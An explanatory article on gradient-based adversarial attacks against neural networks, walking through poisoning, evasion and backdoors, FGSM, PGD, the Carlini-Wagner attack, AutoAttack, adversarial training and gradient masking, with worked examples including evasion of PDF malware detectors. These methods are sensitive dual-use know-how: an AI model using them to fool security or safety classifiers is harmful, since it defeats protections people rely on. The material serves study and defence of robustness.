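# Gradient-based attacks on neural networks: using a model's own training method to corrupt or fool it

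## How a network learns from error, and how an attacker can use the same calculation

Gradient-based attacks make a neural network fail by using the same kind of calculation that trained it. A neural network is a program that uses many adjustable numbers to turn an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "stop sign". During training, software measures how wrong the output is on an example, works out how each number contributed to the error, and adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce it. An attacker can use this calculation to find a small change to a photograph that makes a finished network misread it, or to create training examples that will leave a future network with a fault.

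### Loss, gradients and backpropagation

A network's weights are its adjustable numbers. The simplest network multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. Larger networks repeat this operation in layers, with each layer using the output of the one before it. Between layers, they apply a simple non-linear step, commonly one that replaces every negative number with zero.

Training uses a single number, the loss, to measure how wrong the network is on an example. For a network that outputs a probability p that the answer is "yes", the usual loss is −ln p when the right answer is yes and −ln(1 − p) when it is no. A confident right answer has a loss near zero. On a "yes" example, the loss is 0.01 at p = 0.99, 0.69 at p = 0.5, and 4.6 at p = 0.01.

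The derivative of the loss with respect to one weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. The list of all these derivatives is the gradient, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way and then repeats the process on more examples, often averaging the gradient over a batch of them. With w for the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size, one update is:

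w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Computing the derivatives efficiently is the hard part. Changing each weight slightly and rerunning the network would take one run per weight, and large networks have billions of weights. Backpropagation computes every derivative in a single pass from the output back to the input. It uses the chain rule of calculus: if a affects b and b affects c, then the rate at which c changes with a is the product of the other two rates.

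*An Exercise in Backpropagation* (Nerrise, 2026), a handout from Stanford's computer vision course, starts with an example small enough to work out by hand. The function is f = (x + y) · z, with x = −2, y = 5 and z = −4. The forward pass gives x + y = 3 and then f = −12. In the backward pass, f changes by −4 for each unit increase in the sum x + y, because z is −4. The sum changes by 1 for each unit increase in x, so f changes by −4 × 1 = −4 for each unit increase in x, and the same holds for y. For each unit increase in z, f changes by 3, because the sum is 3. The calculation for each operation uses only that operation's local rate of change and the number passed back from the operation after it, so the method works on a network of any size.

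In that example, x, y and z could each be a weight or a piece of data, because the chain rule gives a derivative for any number that went into the result. Training uses the derivatives with respect to the weights, but the same backward pass can also compute the derivatives with respect to the input.

### One backward pass, two gradients

A classifier with three inputs is enough to show both. Let the weights be w = (2, −1, 1), the input x = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the correct label 1, meaning "yes". The classifier computes a score:

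s = 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.9

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns the score s into a probability, here p = 0.711. Anything above 0.5 counts as a yes, so the classifier is correct but not very confident. Its loss is −ln 0.711 = 0.341.

The backward pass starts with the loss, which changes with p at a rate of −1/p = −1.407. The probability p changes with the score at a rate of p(1 − p) = 0.206. Multiplying the two rates gives p − 1 = −0.289, so raising the score lowers the loss, as it should for a "yes" example. The last step of the chain rule can give the gradient for either the weights or the inputs. The score changes with each weight at a rate equal to the matching input value, so the weight gradient is −0.289x. The score changes with each input value at a rate equal to the matching weight, so the input gradient is −0.289w.

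| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input value x | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Weight w | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Weight gradient, −0.289x | −0.145 | −0.087 | −0.058 |
| Input gradient, −0.289w | −0.578 | 0.289 | −0.289 |

A training step with η = 0.6 subtracts 0.6 times the weight gradient from the weights. They become (2.087, −0.948, 1.035), and the probability of the right answer rises from 0.711 to 0.724. An attacker leaves the weights unchanged and *adds* 0.6 times the input gradient to the input to increase the loss. The input becomes (0.153, 0.473, 0.027), the score falls to −0.141 and the probability of the right answer falls to 0.465, so the classifier now answers no.

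With the same step size, the attack moved the probability much further than the training step did. This is because a step along the input gradient shifts the score in proportion to the sum of the squared weights (6), while a step along the weight gradient shifts it in proportion to the sum of the squared inputs (0.38).

In a deeper network the input gradient has further to travel, but the arithmetic is of the same kind. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, wrote it out for a network with one hidden layer, meaning one layer between input and output. If g is the network's output, the derivative with respect to input i is:

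∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) · Σₖ wₖ · δₖ(1 − δₖ) · vₖᵢ

δₖ is the output of hidden unit k, vₖᵢ is the weight into it from input i, and wₖ is the weight out of it. The formula multiplies the weights and slopes along each route from the input to the output, then adds up the products. The best direction is the same everywhere in the three-input classifier, but here it changes with the input because the values δₖ do, so the attacker has to recompute it after each step.

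Training doesn't require the gradient at the raw input, so the software normally skips the last multiplication, which would compute it. *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), a tutorial for the PyTorch programming library, turns this step on with one line of code that marks the image as needing a gradient. The code otherwise follows the ordinary training routine until the point where the weights would change, then changes the image instead.

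### Contamination and deception

A deception attack alters an input so that an already trained model gives a wrong output. The step along the input gradient described above is a small example. A contamination attack alters training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves.

An attacker who supplies training data to the same classifier can influence its weights. The weight gradient for any example is (p − y)x, where y is the label, so the attacker's choice of x sets the line along which the weights move, and the choice of y sets which way they move along it. If the attacker submits the input (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with the false label 0, the factor p − y is 0.711 instead of −0.289, and a single training step with η = 0.6 lowers the probability of "yes" on that input from 0.711 to 0.677. A false label is the crudest form of contamination, and a human checker may notice it. Attackers can use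 gradients to find the x that will do the most damage, or the one that will do the most damage while its label still looks correct.

The standard names for contamination and deception are poisoning and evasion. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, uses these terms. Its poisoning category is somewhat wider than contamination because it also includes tampering directly with a model's weights. Elsewhere in AI research, "contamination" often means that test questions have leaked into a model's training data, and "deception" often means that a model misleads people. Neither meaning applies here, since a person does the contaminating and the model is deceived.

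A backdoor attack requires the attacker to act in both stages. The attacker plants a behaviour during training and later activates it by adding a chosen trigger, such as a small patch, to an input.

### What the attacker may change, see and want

An attack's success rate means little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker could do. *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's 2018 history of the field, builds the threat model from the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

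The perturbation budget, the most that an attacker may change an example, is the main limit on the attacker's capability in a deception attack. For images, it is usually a maximum change per pixel, written ε. On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, ε = 0.1 allows every pixel to shift by up to a tenth of the range. The budget is a rough way to ensure that a person would still see the original object. Inkawhich found that changes to handwritten digits began to show at ε = 0.15 and were obvious at 0.3, though people could still read the digits. In contamination attacks, the share of the training set that the attacker controls also matters.

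Other kinds of data need other budgets. Biggio and Corona's group attacked detectors of malicious PDF files that worked by counting keywords in a file's internal structure. Removing content can break such a file, but adding to it is easy, so the researchers let the attacker only add keywords and set the budget as the number added. They set each detector to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files. A linear detector, which adds up weighted counts much as the three-input classifier does, then missed nearly all the malicious files after as few as 5 to 10 additions. Because the gradient of a linear score never changes, the attacker kept adding the most heavily weighted keyword until its count reached the cap, then moved to the next.

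Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and so compute exact gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send queries and see the outputs. Many cases fall in between. In one case from the PDF study, the attacker knew the type of detector and which keywords it counted, but had neither its weights nor its training data. Such an attacker could train a substitute model on 100 files and attack that instead, which worked only slightly less often than the white-box attack.

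White-box access is a strong assumption, and researchers use it mainly to measure the worst case. Attackers in the field may not use gradients at all. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring.

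An untargeted deception attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted one must produce a particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. For the three-input classifier, the two goals are the same because each input has only one possible wrong answer. "Targeted" means something different for contamination: a targeted attack makes the trained model fail on a few inputs chosen by the attacker, and the alternative is to degrade the model's performance overall. Biggio and Roli warned that using "targeted" in both senses causes confusion, and the confusion has persisted.

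### Vulnerability note VU#425163

On 19 March 2020 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, published a note, VU#425163, about classifiers trained by gradient descent in general. Security teams normally record a weakness against a product and version number, and a vendor then issues a fix. CERT/CC instead described this problem as "a vulnerability in the algorithm", listed no vendor because no particular product was at fault, and left the usual severity fields blank. The note's examples come from unrelated systems: speech recognition that transcribes whatever the attacker chooses, face recognition that printed glasses frames can fool, and a Tesla that changed lanes on a closed course because of stickers on the road.

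CERT/CC recommended training models on attacked examples, which it called the only well-tested defence. It said this makes attacks much harder but does not guarantee safety, and its note offers no patch. It estimated that known attacks take anywhere from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time.

The note seems right to treat the weakness as a property of a whole class of models, but its wording is too strong in one place and too narrow in another. In its formal definition, the attacker finds a misclassified input within "some arbitrary" distance ε of the original. If that means any distance, however small, the claim is false even for the three-input classifier, where a change must have a length of at least 0.367 (the score of 0.9 divided by the length of w) to bring the score down to zero. The smallest change that works has to be measured for each model.

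The note is too narrow in blaming gradient descent. The linear PDF detector was a support vector machine, a type of classifier whose training solves a different optimisation problem, and it was easy to fool. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, trained their handwritten-digit models with an optimiser called L-BFGS, which uses gradients but is not plain gradient descent, and could fool every one of them. An attacker needs a function with usable derivatives. Training by gradient descent requires such a function, so models trained that way are exposed, but models trained by other methods can be too.

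Linear classifiers, including simplified examples like the one above, share this weakness with deep networks, so depth is not the cause. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which introduced a one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method, makes this point and notes that people had often read the problem as a flaw of deep networks. Measurements by Szegedy and colleagues support it. On digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, they recorded the average change per pixel (as a root mean square) needed to make a model misclassify its entire training set. It was 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units and ranged from 0.062 to 0.14 for linear classifiers, depending on how strongly training had penalized large weights.

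### Origins

Biggio and Roli trace the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past linear filters. Many accounts date it to 2014, when the fragility of deep networks became widely known, but Biggio and Roli call this a misconception. Researchers used gradients to contaminate training data before they used them to deceive trained models. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) used them to craft a single bad training point for classifiers that told pairs of handwritten digits apart. Added to a training set of 100, the point raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20% in the runs they showed. In 2013 the PDF study and Szegedy's group independently used gradients for deception. The PDF attack worked poorly against small neural networks, whose gradient was close to zero over much of the input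 space, until the researchers added a term that drew the altered files towards legitimate ones.

Szegedy's group worked on image recognition, including large networks trained on photographs, and coined the term "adversarial example" for an input altered in this way. To check whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect, they also added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training digits. The network with two 100-unit layers still classified every digit correctly, but crafted changes little more than half as large made it misclassify all of them.

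## Crafting an input that fools a trained model

The input gradient gives an attacker a direction, but the attacker still has to decide how far to move each input value. The usual limit for images lets every pixel change by up to ε, regardless of how much the others change, so the best single step is easy to work out.

### The fast gradient sign method

For a small change δ to the input x, the loss changes by roughly the sum of each input value's change multiplied by its gradient g:

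L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants this sum to be as large as possible while every δᵢ stays between −ε and ε, and can maximise each term on its own. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative the best choice is −ε. The size of gᵢ doesn't affect the choice, so the whole step is:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It raises the approximate loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, which is the most any change within the budget can raise it.

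For the three-input classifier, with weights (2, −1, 1) and input (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the signs of the input gradient are (−, +, −). With ε = 0.25 the input becomes (0.25, 0.55, −0.05), and the score falls from 0.9 to:

s = 2 × 0.25 − 1 × 0.55 + 1 × (−0.05) = −0.1

The probability of the right answer falls from 0.711 to 0.475, so the classifier outputs no. The score drops by 1, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.25 × (2 + 1 + 1). Any ε above 0.225 would have changed the output.

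A step along the gradient itself, scaled so that its largest change is also 0.25, alters the inputs by (−0.25, 0.125, −0.125), so two of them move by only half the allowed amount. The score falls by only 0.75, to 0.15, and the answer stays yes. If the inputs were pixels, the attacker would also have to keep the values between black and white, which would mean raising the third value after the sign step from −0.05 to 0. The sign step would still succeed, with a score of −0.05.

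Images are easy targets because they have many inputs, and the sum of the absolute weights grows with the number of inputs. If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have an average absolute size of m, the sign step shifts the score by ε × m × n. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so their typical combined effect grows only with the square root of n. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and the square root of 784 is 28, so with weights of equal size the crafted change moves the score about 28 times as far as typical noise. Engineers usually make individual weights smaller as the number of inputs grows, which slows the growth of the sum, but the crafted change keeps its advantage over noise.

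For a linear classifier the approximation is exact, so FGSM gives the most damaging change the budget allows. In the original experiments, a logistic regression model that separated 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised it to 99%. A deeper network that classified all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a network misclassified 87.15% of images attacked at ε = 0.1.

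The researchers took these results as evidence that deep networks behave almost linearly around each input, but later measurements complicate that explanation. A network that replaces negative numbers with zero is exactly linear only within small regions of the input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the regions along straight lines leading away from an image and found that the FGSM direction crossed significantly more of them than a random direction did. This contradicts the assumption that the image and its attacked version lie in the same linear region. However, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner tracked the score for the wrong class along the line from an image to its adversarial version and found that it rose at a nearly constant rate (the correlation with a straight line was above 0.9). Both findings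 can hold, because the score may bend slightly at many points along the line and still rise almost steadily, which is all FGSM needs. Where the bends are sharper, one large step can miss an adversarial example that several smaller steps would reach.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient as the input moves. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard white-box attack. For one image, the procedure is:

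1. Start from a random point within the budget, by adding a random amount between −ε and ε to each pixel.
2. Compute the input gradient there and move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back into the budget. Under a per-pixel limit, this means resetting any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value, and keeping all pixels between black and white.
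4. Repeat the step and the projection a fixed number of times, then restart from other random points. The attack succeeds if any run produces a wrong answer.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is called descent even though it increases the loss, because increasing the loss is the same as descending its negative. On the three-input classifier, PGD finds the same input as FGSM. The signs of the gradient never change there, so with ε = 0.25 and α = 0.1, PGD reaches (0.25, 0.55, −0.05) within five steps from every starting point, while FGSM reaches it in one. In a deep network, the signs can change at every step.

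A search of this kind could easily get stuck on a minor peak of the loss. To see how often that happens, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many points far apart from one another, but the final losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attacker who relies only on gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD. If so, a model that withstands PGD should withstand all such attackers.

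To make the model give a particular wrong answer t, the attacker steps *down* the gradient of the loss computed for the label t:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

PGD can use the same rule at every step. The extra steps matter a lot in targeted attacks, which are harder. Carlini and Wagner attacked Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. When they chose the target class at random, FGSM reached it for only 2% of images, even with ε as large as necessary, while an iterated version succeeded on 99%. When they targeted the least likely class, FGSM succeeded on 0% and the iterated version on 98%.

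### The Carlini-Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and push the loss as high as they can. Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round: they fixed the wrong answer and looked for the smallest change that would produce it. Szegedy's group had posed the problem in this form in 2013, and Carlini and Wagner made the search much more effective. Their attack minimises:

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the change, and f measures how far the model is from giving the target answer. To define f they used the logits, the raw scores that a network computes for each class before converting them to probabilities. With Zᵢ for the logit of class i and t for the target:

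f(x′) = max( largest Zᵢ among the other classes − Zₜ, −κ )

With κ = 0, f is positive while another class scores higher than the target and zero otherwise. With a larger κ, the attacker continues until the target leads by κ, which gives a more confident wrong answer.

Using logits avoids a problem with probabilities. When a network is almost certain of the right answer, the target's probability is close to zero and barely responds to small changes in the image. For one objective built on probabilities, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, which is about half a million times larger. A value of c large enough to start the search would then outweigh the size term later on, making the change to the image larger than necessary. Across the seven objectives that Carlini and Wagner compared, the worst produced changes about three times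 as large as the best.

To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, the researchers wrote the altered image as ½(tanh(v) + 1) and searched over v, which can take any value. They repeated the search with different values of c, narrowing down to the smallest one that still made the model give the wrong answer. The resulting changes were so small that rounding each pixel to one of the 256 levels an image file can store sometimes undid their effect, so the researchers repaired the rounded image by adjusting one pixel at a time.

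For the three-input classifier, the shortest change that brings the score to zero has the length of 0.367 given earlier and turns the input into (0.2, 0.45, 0.05). An attacker who wanted to minimize the largest change to any single input would instead alter every input by 0.225, which gives a greater overall length (0.39). The smallest change depends on how size is measured, so Carlini and Wagner built separate attacks for the Euclidean length, the largest change to any pixel and the number of pixels changed. The last of these starts with every pixel allowed to change, runs the Euclidean attack, freezes the pixel that contributed least, and repeats until the Euclidean attack fails.

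All three attacks succeeded on every image tested, even against networks with defensive distillation. That defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, largely by shrinking the gradient to almost nothing. The Euclidean and pixel-count attacks needed changes only a half to a tenth as large as those needed by the best earlier methods. The pixel-count attack altered an average of 410 of about 89,000 pixels to move an ImageNet photograph into a randomly chosen class. With the per-pixel attack, Carlini and Wagner could give a photograph any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel's value, a change no viewer could notice.

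### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

A successful attack proves that a model is vulnerable to a certain change, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that the model is robust, because a better attack might have succeeded. Researchers who test their own defence with a badly tuned attack will therefore overestimate its robust accuracy. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many such overestimates to ordinary PGD's fixed step size and its use of the standard training loss.

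The problem with the loss comes from the scale of the logits. Suppose a model gives three classes the logits 9, 5 and 1, and the first class is correct. Its probability is 0.982, which leaves a usable gradient. If the model's designer multiplies every logit by 100, the model makes exactly the same decisions on every input, but the probability is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero and PGD stands still. Croce and Hein replaced the standard loss with one that ignores scale, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

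DLR = −(correct logit − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

In the example it equals −4/8 = −0.5, both before and after the multiplication.

Auto-PGD (APGD) addresses the step-size problem by adjusting the step as it runs. It begins with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far. The new loss, DLR, made a bigger difference than the step-size change. Averaged over the defended models in one comparison, APGD lowered measured robust accuracy from 54.8% to 54.0% with the standard loss, and to 48.5% with DLR.

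Their complete test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks on each image and counts the model as wrong if any of them succeeds.

| Attack | What it looks for | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with the standard loss | Any wrong answer within the budget | 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD with the DLR loss | Each of the nine highest-scoring wrong answers | 100 steps per answer |
| Targeted FAB | The smallest change that reaches each of those nine answers | 100 steps per answer |
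| Square Attack | Any wrong answer, by random search using only the model's outputs | 5,000 queries |

FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and the target class as flat, moves the input towards it and then re-estimates the boundary. Square Attack uses no gradients, so a defence cannot stop it by making the gradient useless.

The four attacks fail on different models, so testing with only one can make a weak defence look robust. A defence that Pang and colleagues published in 2020 kept 89.5% accuracy against APGD with the standard loss but fell to 0% against the targeted version. FAB left a model by Xiao and colleagues at its clean accuracy of 79.3%, while Square Attack cut it to 20.4%.

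Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 defended models. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight, and one digit classifier fell from a reported 64% to zero. Other attacks can still overestimate robust accuracy. For one network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), accuracy was 51.3% under a 50-step PGD attack and 42.4% under AutoAttack.

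Because AutoAttack has no settings to tune, defenders cannot weaken it by accident, and results from different papers can be compared. It became the default test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended image classifiers. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. Croce and Hein had proposed it only as a minimum test that every new defence should pass. Because a fixed test can favour defences that happen to suit it, *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, asks outsiders to submit attacks designed for a particular model, especially where AutoAttack's results look suspicious.

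Stronger attacks keep appearing. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate robustness, cites one that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. A larger weakness of the standard test may be its budget, which allows only one kind of change at a time. When Talluri compared several kinds on leading CIFAR-10 models, accuracy against the worst kind was 23.5 points below the average across all kinds.

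Few-pixel attacks have their own version of AutoAttack. In November 2026, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* described a method that was significantly stronger than this version on 8 of 18 test settings and level with it on 9. On the CIFAR-10 models, the new method broke 455 images that the older attack had missed, but missed 263 that the older attack had broken. Because one attack can miss images that another breaks, robust accuracy measured by attack is an upper bound on the true figure.

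### Adversarial training

The main reply to these attacks is to train on them. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a contest between the defender, who chooses the weights w, and an attacker, who chooses a change δ for each training example:

minimise over w: the average over examples of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the deception attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. For each batch of images, the defender runs PGD against the current weights, computes the weight gradient on the altered images with their correct labels, and takes a normal training step. The defender then runs a new attack on the next batch, using the updated weights.

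The worst change for each image depends on the weights, which training updates at every step, so it isn't obvious that this procedure should work. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that for a smooth function, the weight gradient computed at the worst-case input gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the theorem does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments, in which the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

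For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact formula. The worst change within the budget lowers the score of a "yes" example by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The three-input classifier at ε = 0.1 therefore trains as if its score were 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and its loss is 0.474 instead of 0.341. Training can reduce that loss by raising the score or by shrinking the weights that the attacker exploits. In deep networks, adversarial training also changes which features a model relies on.

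Szegedy's group had already trained a network on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, but generating the attacks was too slow for the method to be practical. The version in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* used the much faster FGSM and gave equal weight to clean and attacked images. It cut the digit network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. That result was less reassuring than it looked, because the test used the same attack as the training. Mądry and colleagues found that at large ε, networks trained on FGSM learned to handle the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. The failure can be total and hard to spot. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM at ε = 12/255 classified 80.2% of clean images correctly and 0.0% under AutoAttack. (Image files store each pixel value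 as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers often write ε as a fraction of 255.)

Training on PGD produced the first networks with substantial robustness to a wide range of attacks. The 2017 results for two of them were:

| Attack | Digits, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, as in training | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
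| PGD, strongest version tried | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

Without adversarial training, the digit network's accuracy had fallen to 6.4% under FGSM alone. The conjecture about PGD has held up fairly well for the CIFAR-10 model, whose robust accuracy was 44.0% when tested with AutoAttack three years later. But the results for the 49 models showed that the conjecture was a poor general guide to defences, partly because PGD with the standard loss often fails to find high-loss points.

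Network size matters more when training against attacks than in ordinary training. A boundary that keeps a whole box of nearby images on the correct side has to be more intricate than one that separates only the images themselves. When Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest digit networks against PGD, the networks assigned every image to the same class, although the same networks learned to classify digits well when trained on clean images.

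The method also offers no guarantee. PGD searches for the highest loss that any allowed change to an image can cause, but it may not find it. If the defender could compute that maximum exactly and it were small, no allowed change could fool the model on that image. Other researchers train networks so that they can prove a minimum accuracy under attack. For a digit-recognition model by Zhang and colleagues, the proven minimum was 93.3%, close to the 94.0% accuracy that remained under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that provable methods could not yet compete when large changes were allowed.

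### The cost of robustness

Robust models make more mistakes on ordinary images than normally trained models do. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of ordinary images correctly with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary models. Three of the leaderboard's four tracks limit how much each pixel can change, and the fourth limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to 0.5. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

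| Track | Models | Average clean accuracy compared with the best ordinary model | Average clean accuracy compared with an ordinary model of the same or similar design | Most robust model: clean / robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 points | −7.6 points | 93.6% / 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, length 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 points | −3.5 points | 95.5% / 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 points | −17.5 points | 75.1% / 44.8% |
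| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 points | −8.5 points | 78.8% / 62.1% |

Adversarially trained models have lower average clean accuracy on every track, whichever comparison one uses. Comparing them with the best ordinary model overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because that model usually has a different and stronger design. Comparing similar designs is fairer, but Bunzel could find an exact counterpart for only 90 of the models and had to use a related network for another 94. With exact counterparts alone, the average gaps range from 4.0 to 14.0 points. A few models are exceptions, and the best of them beat their counterparts by about 0.4 points.

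The leading CIFAR-10 model has a robust accuracy of 75.28%, up from 44.0% for the 2017 network. But an attacker who has white-box access and can change each pixel by up to about 3% of the brightness range can still fool it on roughly one in five of the images it would otherwise classify correctly. Its error rate on clean images is also higher, at 6.4% compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary model.

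The leader on all four tracks uses a technique from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) that is applied after adversarial training. The technique inserts an extra operation before each non-linear step of the network, which replaces a value with its average over the training set if the two are close. This removes small internal disturbances, including many that an attacker causes, before they reach the next layer.

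Adversarial training also takes a lot of computing. With seven PGD steps per image, each training step needs eight forward and backward passes instead of one, and the strongest recent models also train on large amounts of synthetic data. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) cites a CIFAR-10 training run that used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations and 300 million distinct images, compared with 50,000 in the original training set.

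Habibi's group also reports a robust accuracy of 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without adversarial training, which is higher than the RobustBench leader's. Its network contains units that behave like coupled oscillators and pull one another back towards a consistent state. The researchers first trained it to predict one altered view of an image from another, and then to classify images. The result depends on the network's design, since raising the dimension of each oscillator from two to four improved clean accuracy but sharply reduced robustness.

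The new figure does not replace 75.28%. The oscillators start from random states, so the model can respond differently to the same image each time, and the researchers had to use a variant of AutoAttack that averages the gradient over 20 random draws. Habibi and colleagues say that their result is not directly comparable with the RobustBench scores, and their model is less accurate on clean images than the large adversarially trained ones. They also tested it with black-box and transferred attacks to look for hidden weaknesses. This was sensible, because when Croce and Hein re-tested nine published results for randomised defences in 2020, seven fell by more than 10 points. In July 2026, 75.28% was still the highest score on RobustBench, where Bunzel found no model newer than 2024.

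## When the gradient is hidden, misleading or unavailable

FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack all need an input gradient that points towards a mistake. A defender can make that gradient useless without correcting any of the model's mistakes. The model then scores well against these attacks but is as easy to fool as before. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Rounding is a simple way to hide the gradient. Suppose the defender of the three-input classifier rounds every input to the nearest tenth before computing the score. A slight change to an input usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the rounding step has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, and the chain rule multiplies the rest of the gradient by that zero. PGD gets the gradient (0, 0, 0) and has no direction to follow. But the sign step can still be computed on the undefended classifier. With ε = 0.3, it turns (0.5,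 0.3, 0.2) into (0.2, 0.6, −0.1). Those values are already in tenths, so rounding doesn't change them, and the defended classifier computes a score of −0.3 and wrongly outputs no.

### Causes and warning signs

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three causes of obfuscated gradients. Gradients *shatter* when a defence includes a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding, or is numerically unstable. They become *stochastic* when the defence makes random choices at test time, because one backward pass gives the gradient for only one of those choices. They *vanish or explode* in very long computations, where the chain rule multiplies so many factors that the product becomes extremely small or extremely large.

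A defender may do this by accident, so the same paper lists signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. The iterative attack should be stronger, so it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one, even though the white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows and more.
- Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget. An attacker who may change anything can swap in a picture of something else.
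- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds errors that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget barely raises the success rate.

Any of these is good evidence that a robustness figure is too high, but their absence proves little. Athalye and his co-authors said that the list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, later objected that researchers were treating the list as conclusive. Masking can also be partial. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) interprets high white-box accuracy with only fair black-box accuracy as a mixture of real robustness and masking.

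### Recovering a usable gradient

Athalye's group introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to get around shattered gradients. The attacker runs the defended model unchanged on the forward pass, but on the backward pass replaces the blocked step with a similar function that has a derivative. Rounding returns roughly what it receives, so the identity function, whose derivative is 1, can replace it. In the rounding example, this restores the original input gradient, −0.289w, and the sign step works again. When the researchers used the replacement on both passes, the attack became far weaker or failed completely, because they were attacking a different model.

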